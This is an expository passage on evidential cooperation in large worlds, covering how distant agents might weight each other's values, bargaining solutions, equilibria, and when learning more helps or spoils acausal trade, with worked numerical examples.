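Oesterheld proposes that cooperators maximise a weighted sum of all their utility functions. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this. Suppose that whenever every cooperator likes one option at least as much as another, the compromise also ranks it at least as high. If the cooperators and the compromise all follow expected utility theory, the compromise must then be equivalent to

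λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ

where the *u*'s are the cooperators' utility functions and none of the weights λ is negative. The theorem leaves the weights themselves open.

Treutlein shows that the cooperators must also use the *same* weights to get all the available gains. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets 1 unit of value for each unit that either of them spends on her values. Bob has diminishing returns, and gets √(2*x*) from each person who spends *x* units on his. If they both serve only themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

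Now suppose that Alice spends 2 units on Bob's values, while Bob spends 0.5 on his own values and the rest on Alice's. Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gets 3. If each had spent 1.25 units on Bob's values, Alice would still get 12.5, but Bob would get 3.16. The first arrangement is wasteful because they use different exchange rates. Alice gives up 2 units of her own value for each additional unit she produces for Bob, while Bob could produce that unit by giving up only 1 unit of Alice's value.

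The same is true whenever two agents use different weights, as long as utilities are additively separable and the trade-offs each agent faces change smoothly. If the trade-offs have kinks, slightly different weights can lead to the same acts, so the agents' weights don't have to match exactly.

Alice and Bob should therefore spend the same amount on Bob's values, but this doesn't determine the amount. Both do better than with no deal if each spends any amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units. This corresponds to giving Bob's utility 1.58 to 2.24 times the weight of Alice's.

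### Setting the weights by scaling

One apparently neutral way to choose weights is to scale each agent's utility function so that its worst possible outcome is 0 and its best is 1, then add the functions. But the compromise that maximizes this sum can leave an agent worse off than no deal would.

Suppose a millionaire has a leaking roof and a beggar can fix it. The repair is worth $10,000 to him, and she wouldn't mind doing the work, so they would both gain if he paid her $5,000. But if each one's utility is the square root of their wealth, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the deal with the highest total utility is for her to fix the roof and for him to give her about $507,000. The millionaire would be better off keeping his money and living with the leak, even if this deal would distribute wealth more fairly. The scaling takes no account of what each of them would have without a deal.

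Oesterheld suggests instead scaling every utility function to have the same variance. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have also defended this method because, under certain assumptions, it gives everyone an equal chance of changing the collective decision. Treutlein shows that it can fail in the same way. In his example, the two players' utilities already have equal variance, so the compromise is whatever gives the highest total utility. One player gives up 1 unit so that the other can gain 3, and gets nothing in return.

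In that example, the player who loses out could not have gained from any deal, so the two had nothing to trade. The millionaire's case is more worrying because a deal that was good for both was available. Treutlein concludes that agents should choose an outcome that benefits everyone and then work out which weights it implies. He thinks this holds even for agents who would fix their weights before learning their own position, since they too would need to expect a gain given their beliefs at that point.

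### The Nash bargaining solution

The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks an outcome directly by maximising the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, or what they would get without a deal. The table applies it to Alice and Bob. (Only the row for 1.85 units comes from Treutlein.)

| Each spends on Bob's values | Alice gets | Bob gets | Product of their gains |
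|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 3.46 | 0.60 |
| 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.85 | 0.89 |
| 2.2 | 10.6 | 4.20 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 | 0 |

This solution leaves nobody worse off, and the parties don't have to compare their utilities. If we measured Bob's utility in units a thousand times smaller, every product in the table would be a thousand times larger, and 1.85 would still be the best choice.

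Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could be a focal point for agents across the universe because it follows from a few plausible principles. Two of these are that no gains should go unclaimed and that it shouldn't matter which player we call player 1. Another, which he finds very appealing, is that if we fix what some players get and let the rest renegotiate, those players should end up with what they already had. In a model where players take turns making offers and talks might break down after each rejection, the agreement also approaches the Nash solution as the chance of breakdown approaches zero.

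The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which everyone gets the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Treutlein thinks it treats groups with shared values badly. Suppose three players have one unit of value to divide. Two of them have the same values, so both benefit from whatever goes to those values, and the third has different ones. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each value system, while the Nash solution gives two thirds to the values that two players hold.

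Even two agents who both choose the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could act differently, because it has more than one version. Alice and Bob should each spend about 2.02 units on Bob's values if "the most they could have gained" includes outcomes in which the other party loses, and 1.85 if it doesn't, which is almost exactly what they would spend under the Nash solution.

Treutlein also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival, but he admits that this may be because the Nash solution came first and Nash is famous. Neither reason would apply on another planet, so the simplicity of multiplying the gains seems a better reason to expect other civilisations to think of the Nash solution.

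#### What counts as no deal

Agents who agree to use the Nash solution still need to agree on the disagreement point. The obvious choice is the outcome in which everyone serves only their own values. Nash proposed another, in which each player threatens whatever would most improve their bargaining position.

In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if they serve themselves. Player 2 can threaten an action that would leave player 1 with −3 and himself with 2. If they bargain from this threat, the Nash solution gives 2.5 to player 1 and 4.75 to player 2, so player 1 would have done better without a deal. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in ECL, where nobody bargains, but he leaves the question open.

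Agents may disagree about the default even without threats. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives an example in which another agent has three options: pay $1 so that we get $10, give us $1 at no cost to itself, or do nothing. We can send the agent any amount of money. We might treat the free $1 as the default, while the agent treats doing nothing as the default.

If both sides are sure to do their part, the Nash solution has us send $5 in the first case and $5.50 in the second. (These amounts are not in the original example.) The difference is small because the disputed gift is small. In a trade between civilisations, the disputed part could be much larger, since what a civilisation would do by default might depend on its laws and customs.

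### Why equilibrium doesn't settle it

We might hope that rational agents could rule out most compromises because those compromises would not be stable if everyone expected them. A compromise is stable in the relevant sense if it is a dependency equilibrium in Treutlein's model.

Formally, this is a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts. For each act an agent might choose, the distribution gives the probabilities of what the others do if she chooses it, and so the act's expected utility. The distribution is an equilibrium if no act has a higher expected utility than the acts she might actually choose. (If she is certain not to choose an act, these probabilities are undefined. The definition gets around this by giving every act a small probability and letting it shrink towards zero.)

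Treutlein proves that any compromise that leaves nobody worse off than no trade is a dependency equilibrium. For example, suppose Alice and Bob are nearly certain that each will spend 1.5 units on Bob's values. They also believe that if either does anything else, the other will serve only his or her own values. Alice then expects 12 if she spends 1.5 units and at most 10 otherwise, while Bob expects 3.46 if he spends 1.5 units and at most 3.16 otherwise. Both should therefore spend 1.5 units, as they expected. The same argument works for 2.2 units and any other amount in the range.

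Requiring a compromise to be an equilibrium therefore rules out very few compromises. Treutlein shows that even the result of bargaining from threats is an equilibrium, though it can leave someone worse off than no deal would.

Alice needs to know how Bob's choice depends on hers. If her choosing the Nash solution is good evidence that he will choose it too, she should choose it. Treutlein says this rests on a judgment that it is psychologically plausible for similar agents who look for plausible principles to find the same ones. He doesn't derive it from the mathematics.

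A mismatch may do little harm. If Alice spends 1.5 units on Bob's values and Bob spends 2.2 on hers, each has chosen the compromise that is better for themselves. Alice gets 11.3, the same as under the Nash solution, and Bob gets 3.83 instead of 3.85. Neither will be worse off than without a deal as long as both amounts are between 1.25 and 2.5. (This calculation is not Treutlein's.) Each does worst when both choose the end of the range that favours the other.

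With three or more agents, this protection can fail. Cat would have been fine if Ann and Ben had both followed the same plan, whichever of the two it was, but they followed different plans and she got nothing.

### Leaving some agents out

Some agents may do better by leaving others out of the deal. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can each produce 3 units for themselves, 2.5 for each of players 1 and 2, or 2 for each of the three players. Player 3 can produce 3 units for himself or 0.5 for each of the others. If everyone serves their own values, they get 3 each.

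| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Under the Nash solution, player 3 gains the most and does nothing for anyone else. Players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by ignoring him, so they have little reason to accept 4.33. The outcome in the last row is stable because no group of players could all do better by breaking away from it.

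Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if utilities are additively separable and the agents left out of a deal don't make threats. But that outcome may leave some agents worse off than if nobody had traded. In another example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 without a deal, because player 3 benefits when the other two pursue their own goals. A deal that includes everyone could give them 6, 6 and 17. However, players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by cooperating only with each other, which leaves player 3 with 5 instead of the 15 he would get without any deal.

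Finnveden describes a similar game with money, in which two players can make $2 each by cooperating, but this takes $2 from a third. No deal among all three can give the pair that much without leaving the third player with a loss. He suggests that she might still help the other two, hoping that her help is evidence they will send some money back, so that she might lose $1.50 instead of $2. But he doesn't know whether it would be reasonable for her to believe this.

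These examples are in tension with Oesterheld's view that we may have good reason to help cooperators who can do nothing in return, since others may then do the same for us. Players 1 and 2 could accept this view and still leave player 3 out if they already know that nobody in the game can return the favour. In a large universe, they would rarely know that. An agent who ignores those with little to offer should expect agents elsewhere to do the same, and she may have little to offer some of them.

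CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which uses ECL's older name, also points out that including more value systems isn't always better. It describes how agents might form clusters around shared priorities. For example, four value systems might favour one project and another four a different project. If every agent works on its own cluster's project, all eight value systems benefit without anyone having to work out a compromise between them.

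With clusters, an agent would need to know less, since it could concentrate on a few value systems similar to its own. But the agents would then have to agree on the boundaries between clusters. An agent whose values lie between two clusters might work for one while the agents in both assume it belongs to the other.

### When agents start from different beliefs

All agents in Treutlein's model start from a common prior, so each can work out what agents of every other type believe, even if those beliefs differ from its own.

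Real agents would start from different evidence. One civilisation might share its planet with three other intelligent species, while another has never met any. They could reason equally well and still reach different estimates of how common each value system is. These estimates affect the compromise because the version of the Nash solution that Treutlein uses weights each type by its prior probability. This weighting makes sense, since the result shouldn't change if we relabel half the members of a type as a new type with the same values and abilities. But it means that agents with different estimates will choose different compromises.

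We can estimate the loss with his square-root example. Suppose two types are equally common, but each believes it makes up three quarters of all agents and wrongly assumes everyone agrees with this estimate. Each type then spends 85% of its resources on itself and 15% on the other. Both get 0.65, compared with 0.5 without a deal and 0.71 if they had all known the true proportions, so they lose about a quarter of the possible gain. (These figures, and those in the next two paragraphs, are not in his paper.)

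Each type also overestimates its gain. It thinks the other type will spend 85% on it, and so expects to gain 23%. If it knew the other type would spend only 15% on it, it would expect to gain only 5%, by its own estimate of how common the types are. As with the double decrease, your gain depends on how common others think you are, but here you don't know what they think.

Agreeing on the wrong estimate can be worse than disagreeing. If everyone believes that type 2 makes up three quarters of all agents, everyone spends 85% on type 2, and type 1 gets 0.39, less than the 0.5 it would have got by ignoring ECL. Agents therefore need estimates that are both fairly accurate and widely shared, and a focal point doesn't guarantee either.

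### Agents in unequal positions

Agents also differ in what they can do for each other, so one side of a trade may be unable to do what the other does. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden proposes a general policy in which each agent looks for a plan that assigns an act to everyone. The plan should benefit each agent in expectation, be fair, leave no gains unclaimed and be a natural one for others to find.

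In Finnveden's simplest unequal case, a woman can pay $1 to give her partner $5, and he can send her any amount of money. Each thinks that following a policy of making these payments makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. She gains on average if the policy sets his payment above $2, and he gains if it is below $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, because both then expect to gain about 17 cents.

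If we maximise the product of their expected gains instead, the answer is $2.25, which gives her 12.5 cents and him 25. Either amount is reasonable. Splitting the gains equally works for money, but it is harder to apply to agents who want art and agents who want less suffering, because they have no common unit for measuring their gains.

Finnveden also works out when two large groups can trade at all. Let *l* be what a member of a group gives up by its own values, and *g* what the group receives from each member of the other group. Let *c* be how much one agent's choice raises the probability that another follows the policy, with the first letter below showing who chooses and the second who responds. If at least one group can adjust the size of its contribution, a deal is possible when

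(*c*ᴀʙ × *c*ʙᴀ) / (*c*ᴀᴀ × *c*ʙʙ) × (*g*ᴀ × *g*ʙ) / (*l*ᴀ × *l*ʙ) > 1

Suppose that group A wants paperclips but could make six staples with the resources it needs for one paperclip. Group B wants staples and needs the same resources to make either. Each agent's choice raises the probability that others choose the same way, by 20 percentage points for members of its own group and by 10 for members of the other. The left-hand side is then (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6, or 1.5, so the groups can trade.

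The condition doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups because the terms of the deal can adjust for them. If the groups are equally large, each staple lover has to make between two and three paperclips for every paperclip that a paperclip lover gives up. If there are half as many staple lovers, each has to make between four and six. So agents who disagree about the sizes of the groups may agree that a deal exists but disagree about its terms. Finnveden notes that disagreements about group size could arise naturally, because each agent may take its own existence as evidence that agents like itself are common.

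His calculation assumes that everyone knows the numbers and correlations, and knows that everyone else knows them. He is optimistic that cooperation could survive a lot of variation and uncertainty, although fair deals would be harder to find.

#### Is there a right answer about correlation?

Agents might never come to agree about the correlations, however much they learn. When Alice asks how likely Bob is to cooperate if she does, neither has decided yet, so she has to use rules of thumb about how reasoning like theirs tends to turn out. Experience corrects her rules about what actually happens, but rarely those about what *would* have happened.

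Suppose Alice considers making a commitment but decides against it because she predicts that Bob would respond badly, when he would have cooperated. Since she never makes the commitment, neither of them finds out that she was wrong, and she may make the same mistake next time. The correlations are partly subjective in the sense that two agents could agree on every fact they can check and still have different beliefs about how their decisions are linked.

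How serious this is depends on whether good reasoners end up with similar rules of thumb. If a small set of methods works best for predicting almost everything, advanced agents will probably all find it, and their beliefs about correlations should be similar. If many sets work equally well, their beliefs may differ. Occasionally trying things at random would expose some mistakes but could also disrupt cooperation that was already working.

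Treutlein sees a related difficulty in forming beliefs about a similar agent, because you have to work out what it would do while it is trying to work out what you would do. He thinks you can't fully settle these beliefs before you choose, because how you intend to respond to the other agent may affect what you should expect it to do. He therefore doubts that there is a principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade in which agents simulate each other.

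### Agreeing on something less specific

Agents may find it easier to agree if they aim for less. CLR suggests simple rules called cooperation heuristics. One is to help other cooperators' values when doing so barely sets back your own, and to avoid harming theirs for a small gain. Agents could follow this rule without calculating any weights, and many would probably think of it. But it would achieve far less than the best possible compromise.

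Simple rules can also favour some values over others. CLR imagines two value systems called Straightforwardism and Complicatedism. Straightforwardists want much the same things as most cooperators, so they do well if everyone looks for popular projects and doesn't think too hard. Complicatedists are difficult to help, so they want everyone to pay close attention to unusual values. Each group is tempted to adopt the rule that suits it and assume that everyone else will do the same. But Straightforwardists would choose the careless rule because it benefits them, and Complicatedists don't share that reason. CLR recommends choosing rules that would spread the gains evenly if everyone followed them carefully.

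The hope in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* rests on an even simpler idea, that many agents will find it natural to commit to serving the combined values of those they cooperate with. The paper mentions unpublished work arguing that differences in agents' options make ECL irrelevant, but predicts that these differences will only reduce the gains or the number of possible partners.

This commitment would help with some of the problems above, because Alice and Bob wouldn't need to have the same options or decide in advance what each will do. But "combined values" doesn't specify any weights, so agents who made the same commitment in good faith could still choose different ones. One might weight value systems by how many agents hold them, another by how much those agents can contribute, and a third might use the Nash solution. If their weights were close, they would probably lose little,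 just as Alice and Bob lost little when they chose different amounts. If one of them gave almost no weight to a value system whose holders were making large sacrifices for the others, those holders could end up worse off than without a deal.

A commenter on the piece questioned whether your future self would have reason to honour the commitment, since her choice may be evidence only about agents who face a decision like hers.

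The commenter adds that practical steps to influence her have the same problem. The more specific these steps are, the more they depend on your own circumstances, and the less reason you have to think that distant agents are choosing the same ones. An agent faces the same difficulty when it turns the commitment into a particular set of weights, because it must then rely on its own estimates of who the other cooperators are and what they can do.

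## When learning more helps the trade and when it undoes it

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who decides alone never loses, on average, by looking at free evidence first, if she responds to it rationally. But agents in ECL depend on one another's choices, and when one of them learns something, agents who reason alike have probably learned something similar. If each then does what is best given what it has learned, all of them may end up worse off than if none had learned anything.

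Whether this happens depends on what they learn. An agent could learn more about what others value, her own position, or what others have decided.

### Finding out what others want

Suppose you and a distant partner make perfectly correlated decisions, and each of you knows only that the other has one of two equally likely value systems. Helping means giving up 6 units. It gives the other agent 10 units if you aim at the right value system, and nothing if you aim at the wrong one. If you both guess, each of you gives up 6 and can expect 5 in return, so there is no trade. If you both know the other's values, each of you gives up 6 and receives 10. (These numbers, and the variations on them below, are only an illustration.)

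Research that reveals the values is therefore worth up to 4 units to each of you. One study can guide many decisions, so even a study that uses up 400 units is worthwhile if it gives each side more than 100 chances to help.

You benefit from your partner's research rather than your own. If your doing the research and helping made her only 80 percentage points more likely to do the same, you could expect 8 units instead of 10, and the research would be worth at most 2.

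Learning a little more may be worth nothing. Helping breaks even when 60% of guesses are right, so a study that raises accuracy from 50% to 58% changes nobody's decision. A study that raises it to 70% makes the trade worth 1 unit.

The example suggests that research can be worth more when you would trade without it than when ignorance prevents the trade. If helping took only 3 units, you would gain 2 by guessing and 7 by knowing, so the research would be worth 5. If helping took 9 units, you wouldn't trade on a guess, and the research would be worth only 1. Someone who agrees with Oesterheld that rough guesses are good enough therefore has at least as much reason to improve them as someone who doesn't.

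Research may also help some agents more than others. CLR notes that many agents presumably know and understand simple value systems, such as versions of utilitarianism, while few understand parochial ones. Suppose your values are complicated and your partner's are simple. After some research, you always help her successfully, but half of her attempts to help you still fail. You would refuse the original deal, because you would give up 6 units for an expected 5. If you gave 70% as much help as before, you would both gain, since you would give up 4.2 units for an expected 5 and she would give up 6 for 7.

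The minimal version of ECL, in which you cooperate mainly with the value systems you already know well, needs no such research. CLR points out that following it makes civilisations with completely alien values more likely to do the same among themselves. But it gives up any gains from trading with agents whose values you don't know.

### Finding out your own position

Oesterheld uses a remote-controlled cake maker to show how information can spoil a deal. Tomorrow, two agents will each receive two buttons for a machine that makes only one flavour of cake. Each agent can press only one button, either the one that sends themselves a cake or the one that sends the other agent 1.2 cakes. The strawberry lover gets 2 units from a strawberry cake and 1 from a vanilla cake, and the vanilla lover gets the reverse. They can't communicate, but they think alike.

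Today, neither of them knows which flavour the machine makes. If the two flavours are equally likely, their options are worth the following amounts. (The figures follow from Oesterheld's set-up, but he doesn't list them.)

| Plan | Each expects today | Strawberry lover gets if it's vanilla | Vanilla lover gets if it's vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their cake | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Both send cake to the other | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
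| All cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour | 2.2 | 0 | 4.4 |

Under the last plan, the agent who prefers the flavour gets one cake from her own button and 1.2 from the other agent's. She values each cake at 2 units, so the 2.2 cakes are worth 4.4 units to her. Today each agent has a 50% chance of being the one who prefers the flavour, so both should choose this plan.

Tomorrow they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The strawberry lover now gets nothing from the plan and would get 1 unit by keeping his cake, so he no longer wants to follow it. Oesterheld suggests that if they chose a compromise then, it might be more natural to count the strawberry lover's utility double. They would then each send cake to the other, as in the middle row. This is still better than keeping it, but an agent who knew in advance that they would choose this way would expect only 1.8 units. Learning the flavour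 too early loses each of them 0.4 units on average, more than half of the 0.7 they could have gained by trading.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem with insurance in 1971. Suppose a flood will destroy one of two farmers' crops, and each is equally likely to lose theirs. The other crop will be 100 sacks, and each farmer's utility is the square root of how many sacks they have. If they agree in advance to split the surviving crop, each is sure of √50, or about 7.1. Without the agreement, each has an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 5 on average. But if an accurate forecast says whose field will flood before they have signed anything, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign. The same forecast would do no harm a day after they signed. (The farmers are an invented example.)

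Unlike the farmers, the cake lovers don't mind risk. They gain by sending each cake to the person who values it most. But both deals require people to agree before they know who will be giving and who will be receiving.

Sometimes learning more makes a deal impossible. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (EDT is evidential decision theory) describes a case in which Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of becoming powerful. Beforehand, both could gain from agreeing that if only one becomes powerful, that one will help the other. Once they know who it is, the powerful one has nothing to gain from the deal, because the other has nothing to offer.

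If both sides still have something to offer, they may be able to adjust the terms, as Treutlein's example shows. In it, a selfish act produces 3 units for the agent's own type, and a shared act produces 2 for each type. Suppose one type makes up three quarters of all agents, but nobody knows which. Each agent should then think it 75% likely that she belongs to the common type. The probability that any other agent shares her type is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. She expects 1.875 units if everyone is selfish and 2 if everyone shares, so she prefers sharing.

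Now suppose that agents learn from a census of the universe which type is common. Members of the common type would get 2.25 units if everyone were selfish, so they no longer want everyone to share. But they would accept a deal in which they share 40% of the time and the rare type always shares. The common type then gets 2.45 units, and the rare type gets 1.1, up from 0.75 without a deal. Averaged over an agent's chances of belonging to each type, this is about 2.11 units, more than the 2 they expected before the census. (These calculations are not in Treutlein's paper.) So a census undoes the trade only if agents can't change how much each side gives.

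### Sticking to the plan you would have made

The farmers can protect their deal by signing a contract before the forecast. Distant agents can't sign anything, but they might get the same result through updateless choice, which means following the policy they would have chosen before learning their own positions. CLR calls this approach to ECL "updateless compromise."

An updateless agent still uses information. When an apple might taste foul, her best policy is to throw it away if it does and eat it otherwise. But she judges each policy from the point of view she had before she knew which situation she would be in. So the strawberry lover would send his cake to the vanilla lover even after learning that the machine makes vanilla.

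The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which Oesterheld also discusses. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you get $10,000, but only if the predictor thinks you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of $4,950 (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100). Oesterheld thinks you should still pay after you learn that the coin landed tails.

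Many people find this hard to accept, because you would be giving up money for the sake of a situation that you know isn't yours. The strawberry lover is in a similar position. Under the plan, he would send away a real cake because a strawberry cake might have come, even though he knows that none is coming.

This objection is weaker in a large universe, where some agents really are in the other situation. Other machines make strawberry cake, and vanilla lovers elsewhere must decide whether to send it away. If our strawberry lover cares about all strawberry lovers, his sticking to the plan is good news by his own values, because it is evidence that those vanilla lovers are sticking to it too. He doesn't need to be updateless to conclude this. Oesterheld similarly remarks that a compromise that is bad for you in this universe may be good for you in others. He doubts that agents will often learn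 enough to want different weights, since that would require broad and reliable knowledge of the whole multiverse.

But some discoveries would be about the whole multiverse, such as how common each value system is. If an agent learns that her values are common everywhere, then nobody anywhere is in the situation where they turned out to be rare. If she still keeps to the old terms, she really is acting for the sake of something that didn't happen, and only updateless choice would support doing that.

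It is also unclear how much of its knowledge an updateless agent should set aside. Oesterheld's main argument is that an agent benefits from committing itself before it receives information, which supports setting aside only what it learns afterwards. He mentions other arguments for also setting aside what it already knows, but says they are more complicated and not well established. Humans thinking about ECL already know what they value, which is a large part of their position. If they had to set this knowledge aside too, they might end up serving values they don't hold, because they could have held them.

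Finnveden raises a different problem: an evidential decision theorist might not choose to become updateless. He imagines that Alice and Bob each design a successor to play a game in which each successor can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can build either a successor that never pays or an updateless one. She thinks Bob is 50% likely to build an updateless successor, which would almost certainly do whatever hers did. But she thinks her choice of design is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

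Alice's updateless successor would pay, because its payment would be evidence that Bob's successor was paying too. But Alice's decision to build it doesn't make her any more likely to receive Bob's money, so to her the dollar is wasted, and she does better to build the successor that never pays. Finnveden concludes that she would want her successor to help the agents *she* was correlated with when she designed it, and to ignore its new correlations.

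A more limited commitment might solve some of these problems. Finnveden compares ECL to a market in which people aren't sure how much they value one another's goods. If they investigate, the goods can go to whoever values them most, which is good for everyone. But the findings also change how much each person's own goods will fetch, which creates winners and losers. This risk is neutral on average, so it is bad only for people who dislike risk. He suggests it might be best for everyone to commit to their current beliefs about bargaining power before investigating. He hasn't shown this is best, and he knows of no neat algorithm that would do the same for agents in ECL.

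### Finding out what others have decided

In another of Oesterheld's examples, you are playing the donation game and take your postcard, marked C, to the post office. The postal worker has watched these games for years and now predicts the replies almost perfectly. He tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and hands you a pen in case you want to change your answer.

If you trust him, you can expect $2 from cooperating and $7 from defecting. Your choice is no longer evidence about what the other players will do, because you already know. The same would be true if he had said that all of them would cooperate. He tells every player his predictions, so nearly all of them defect, and they earn far less than the $38 each they could have had. Oesterheld calls this "lack of knowledge is evidential power", a phrase he adapts from the writer Paul Almond.

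Predictions don't have to be perfect to have this effect. Suppose each of the other players is 60% likely to cooperate if you do and 40% likely if you don't. This difference of 20 percentage points is more than the 13 or so that the donation game requires. Now you receive a separate prediction about each player. If the predictions are right 70% of the time whatever the players do, your choice still makes a difference of about 17 points per player, so you should cooperate. If they are right 80% of the time, the difference falls just below what you need, and at 90% it is only about 7 points. It doesn't matter whether the predictions are encouraging. (This calculation is not Oesterheld's.)

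An updateless player would ignore the postal worker's prediction and cooperate. If the players are correlated and all updateless, the postal worker will also predict more cooperation, because hearing his predictions doesn't stop them from cooperating.

Learning someone's decision removes your reason to cooperate only if you were hoping for help from that person. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, each usually learns whether the person on their right has paid. Alice's choice therefore gives her little evidence about that person, but it is still evidence about the person on her left, who hasn't decided yet and is the only one who can send her money. So she should probably pay whether or not the person on her right did.

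#### Do people cooperate more when they know less?

Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) found something similar in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, a study of how people play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. When participants knew that the other player had defected, 97% defected. When they knew that the other player had cooperated, 84% defected. But when they didn't know what the other player had done, only 63% defected.

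This is odd because the other player must have either cooperated or defected. Participants cooperated 37% of the time when they didn't know which. But at most 19% of the time, they would have cooperated after learning at least one of the two answers. So at least 18% of the time, they cooperated without knowing but would have defected whichever answer they had learned. Psychologists call this a disjunction effect.

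This is what we would expect if some people reason superrationally, since a player can treat her own choice as evidence about the other player's only if she doesn't already know it. But Shafir and Tversky offered other explanations. They argued that people often fail to think through each possibility when they face uncertainty. A player who knows what the other has done is choosing between two outcomes, and can easily see that defecting is better for her. A player who doesn't know is considering four outcomes, and may be drawn to mutual cooperation without asking what she would do if she knew the other's choice. They also suggested that people sometimes act *as if* their choice could affect the other player's, even though they know it can't.

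Some participants may have wanted to be nice to anyone who hadn't yet let them down. This could explain a cooperation rate above 3%, but it doesn't easily explain why people were nicer to someone who might have defected than to someone who had definitely cooperated.

The results therefore show that information can reduce cooperation, but not that participants were reasoning about correlations. A better test would vary how similar the players were. If people treat their choices as evidence, withholding the information should increase cooperation much more between players who know they think alike than between strangers who know they don't.

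### Finding out whose decisions are linked

Finnveden argues that learning how strongly your decision is correlated with someone else's is usually less dangerous to the trade than learning what they decided, as long as nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice. Suppose you think your cooperating makes a partner 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate. You might discover that the true figure is 50 points or 10, but on average you should expect it to stay at 30, whereas learning what your partner actually did always reduces it to zero.

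In a symmetrical trade, agents should therefore want this evidence if they can get it cheaply. Finnveden gives an example in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test will show whether one paying makes the other 50 or only 10 percentage points more likely to pay. If the two results are equally likely, Alice should expect to lose 10 cents by paying without the test. If they both take the test and pay only when the correlation is strong, she gains an average of 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1), or 25 cents, so the test makes the trade worthwhile. If the strong correlation were 80% likely, she would already gain an average of 26 cents by paying without the test. Testing first would raise this to 40 cents, so the test would be worth up to 14 cents to her.

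*Asymmetric ECL with Evidence*, another of Finnveden's posts from 2023, extends his condition for trade between unlike groups to agents who can gather evidence about their correlations. His paperclip and staple makers show why such evidence matters. The figure that has to be above 1 for them to trade came to 1.5, with each agent's choice shifting members of the other group by 10 points. Suppose that the 10 is only an average, and the true shift is either 14 or 6. With 14, the result is 2.9 and the groups can trade. With 6, it is 0.54, and at least one group would lose from any deal. If both groups can find out which it is, they can trade only when it benefits them both. (This illustration is not taken from the post.)

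Finnveden's results are stranger when influence runs in one direction, as in the circle of three from *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*. In his version, Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's, and each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice should again help the person whose choice is evidence about hers, Carol, because doing so is evidence that Bob will help Alice. If each person's choice to help makes the next person 50 percentage points more likely to help, Alice can expect to gain 50 cents.

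Now suppose that each link is really either perfect or absent, with equal probability, and that each agent can pay 10 cents to find out about one link. Alice does better to check whether Carol's choice is evidence about her own, and to help Carol only if it is. Bob will then check whether Alice's choice is evidence about his, and will help her in exactly the cases where her choice makes a difference. This gives Alice an expected gain of 90 cents. If she instead checks whether her choice is evidence about Bob's, and helps Carol only if it is, Bob will probably follow the same policy and help Alice only when his choice is evidence about Carol's. Alice then expects to gain only 15 cents.

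On this account, an agent should find out who can influence *her*, but has no direct reason to find out whom she can influence. Finnveden calls this "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him, though he finds it reassuring that the symmetrical cases agree with common sense.

An agent who can't bind her future self has another reason to be cautious about learning more. New evidence may change which agents her later decisions are correlated with. Her future self would then help those agents and might stop helping the ones she is correlated with now. Finnveden thinks she should look for evidence mainly when it bears on her present and future correlations in the same way.

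### What to investigate first

If Oesterheld is right that rough guesses are good enough for trade, the safest thing to study is what would count as helping the values we already think are widespread. Learning this lets everyone help those values more effectively and has little effect on how much weight each value system gets in the compromise. He is more worried about discoveries that would change the weights, and thinks it would be important to persuade superrational agents to become updateless before they make such discoveries.

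Agents in Treutlein's model also have good reason to find out how common each value system is, provided that they all learn the same thing. In an extension of his square-root example, one type again makes up three quarters of all agents, but nobody knows which. The compromise then raises an agent's expected utility by about 17%. If everyone learns which type is common and adjusts the terms, the average gain rises to about 26%. Evidence that each agent gathers privately is riskier, because if each type became convinced that it was the common one, the gain would fall to about 5%.

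Someone who suspects, as DiGiovanni does, that we are correlated mainly with agents like ourselves should study correlation first. In the example where helping takes 6 units from the helper and is worth 10 to the recipient, research into others' values is worth nothing if your helping makes your partner less than 60 percentage points more likely to help you. Buhler also puts correlation first among the conditions for acting on ECL in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*.

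Such research could well lead people to stop cooperating. If it showed that the correlation had never existed, it would save them from giving something up for nothing. Accurate predictions of how many distant agents cooperate are more dangerous, because they could remove what had been a good reason to cooperate. Humans are nowhere near making such predictions. A superintelligence that could model how other civilisations develop might be able to, and it would do better to settle its policy on cooperation before running the models.
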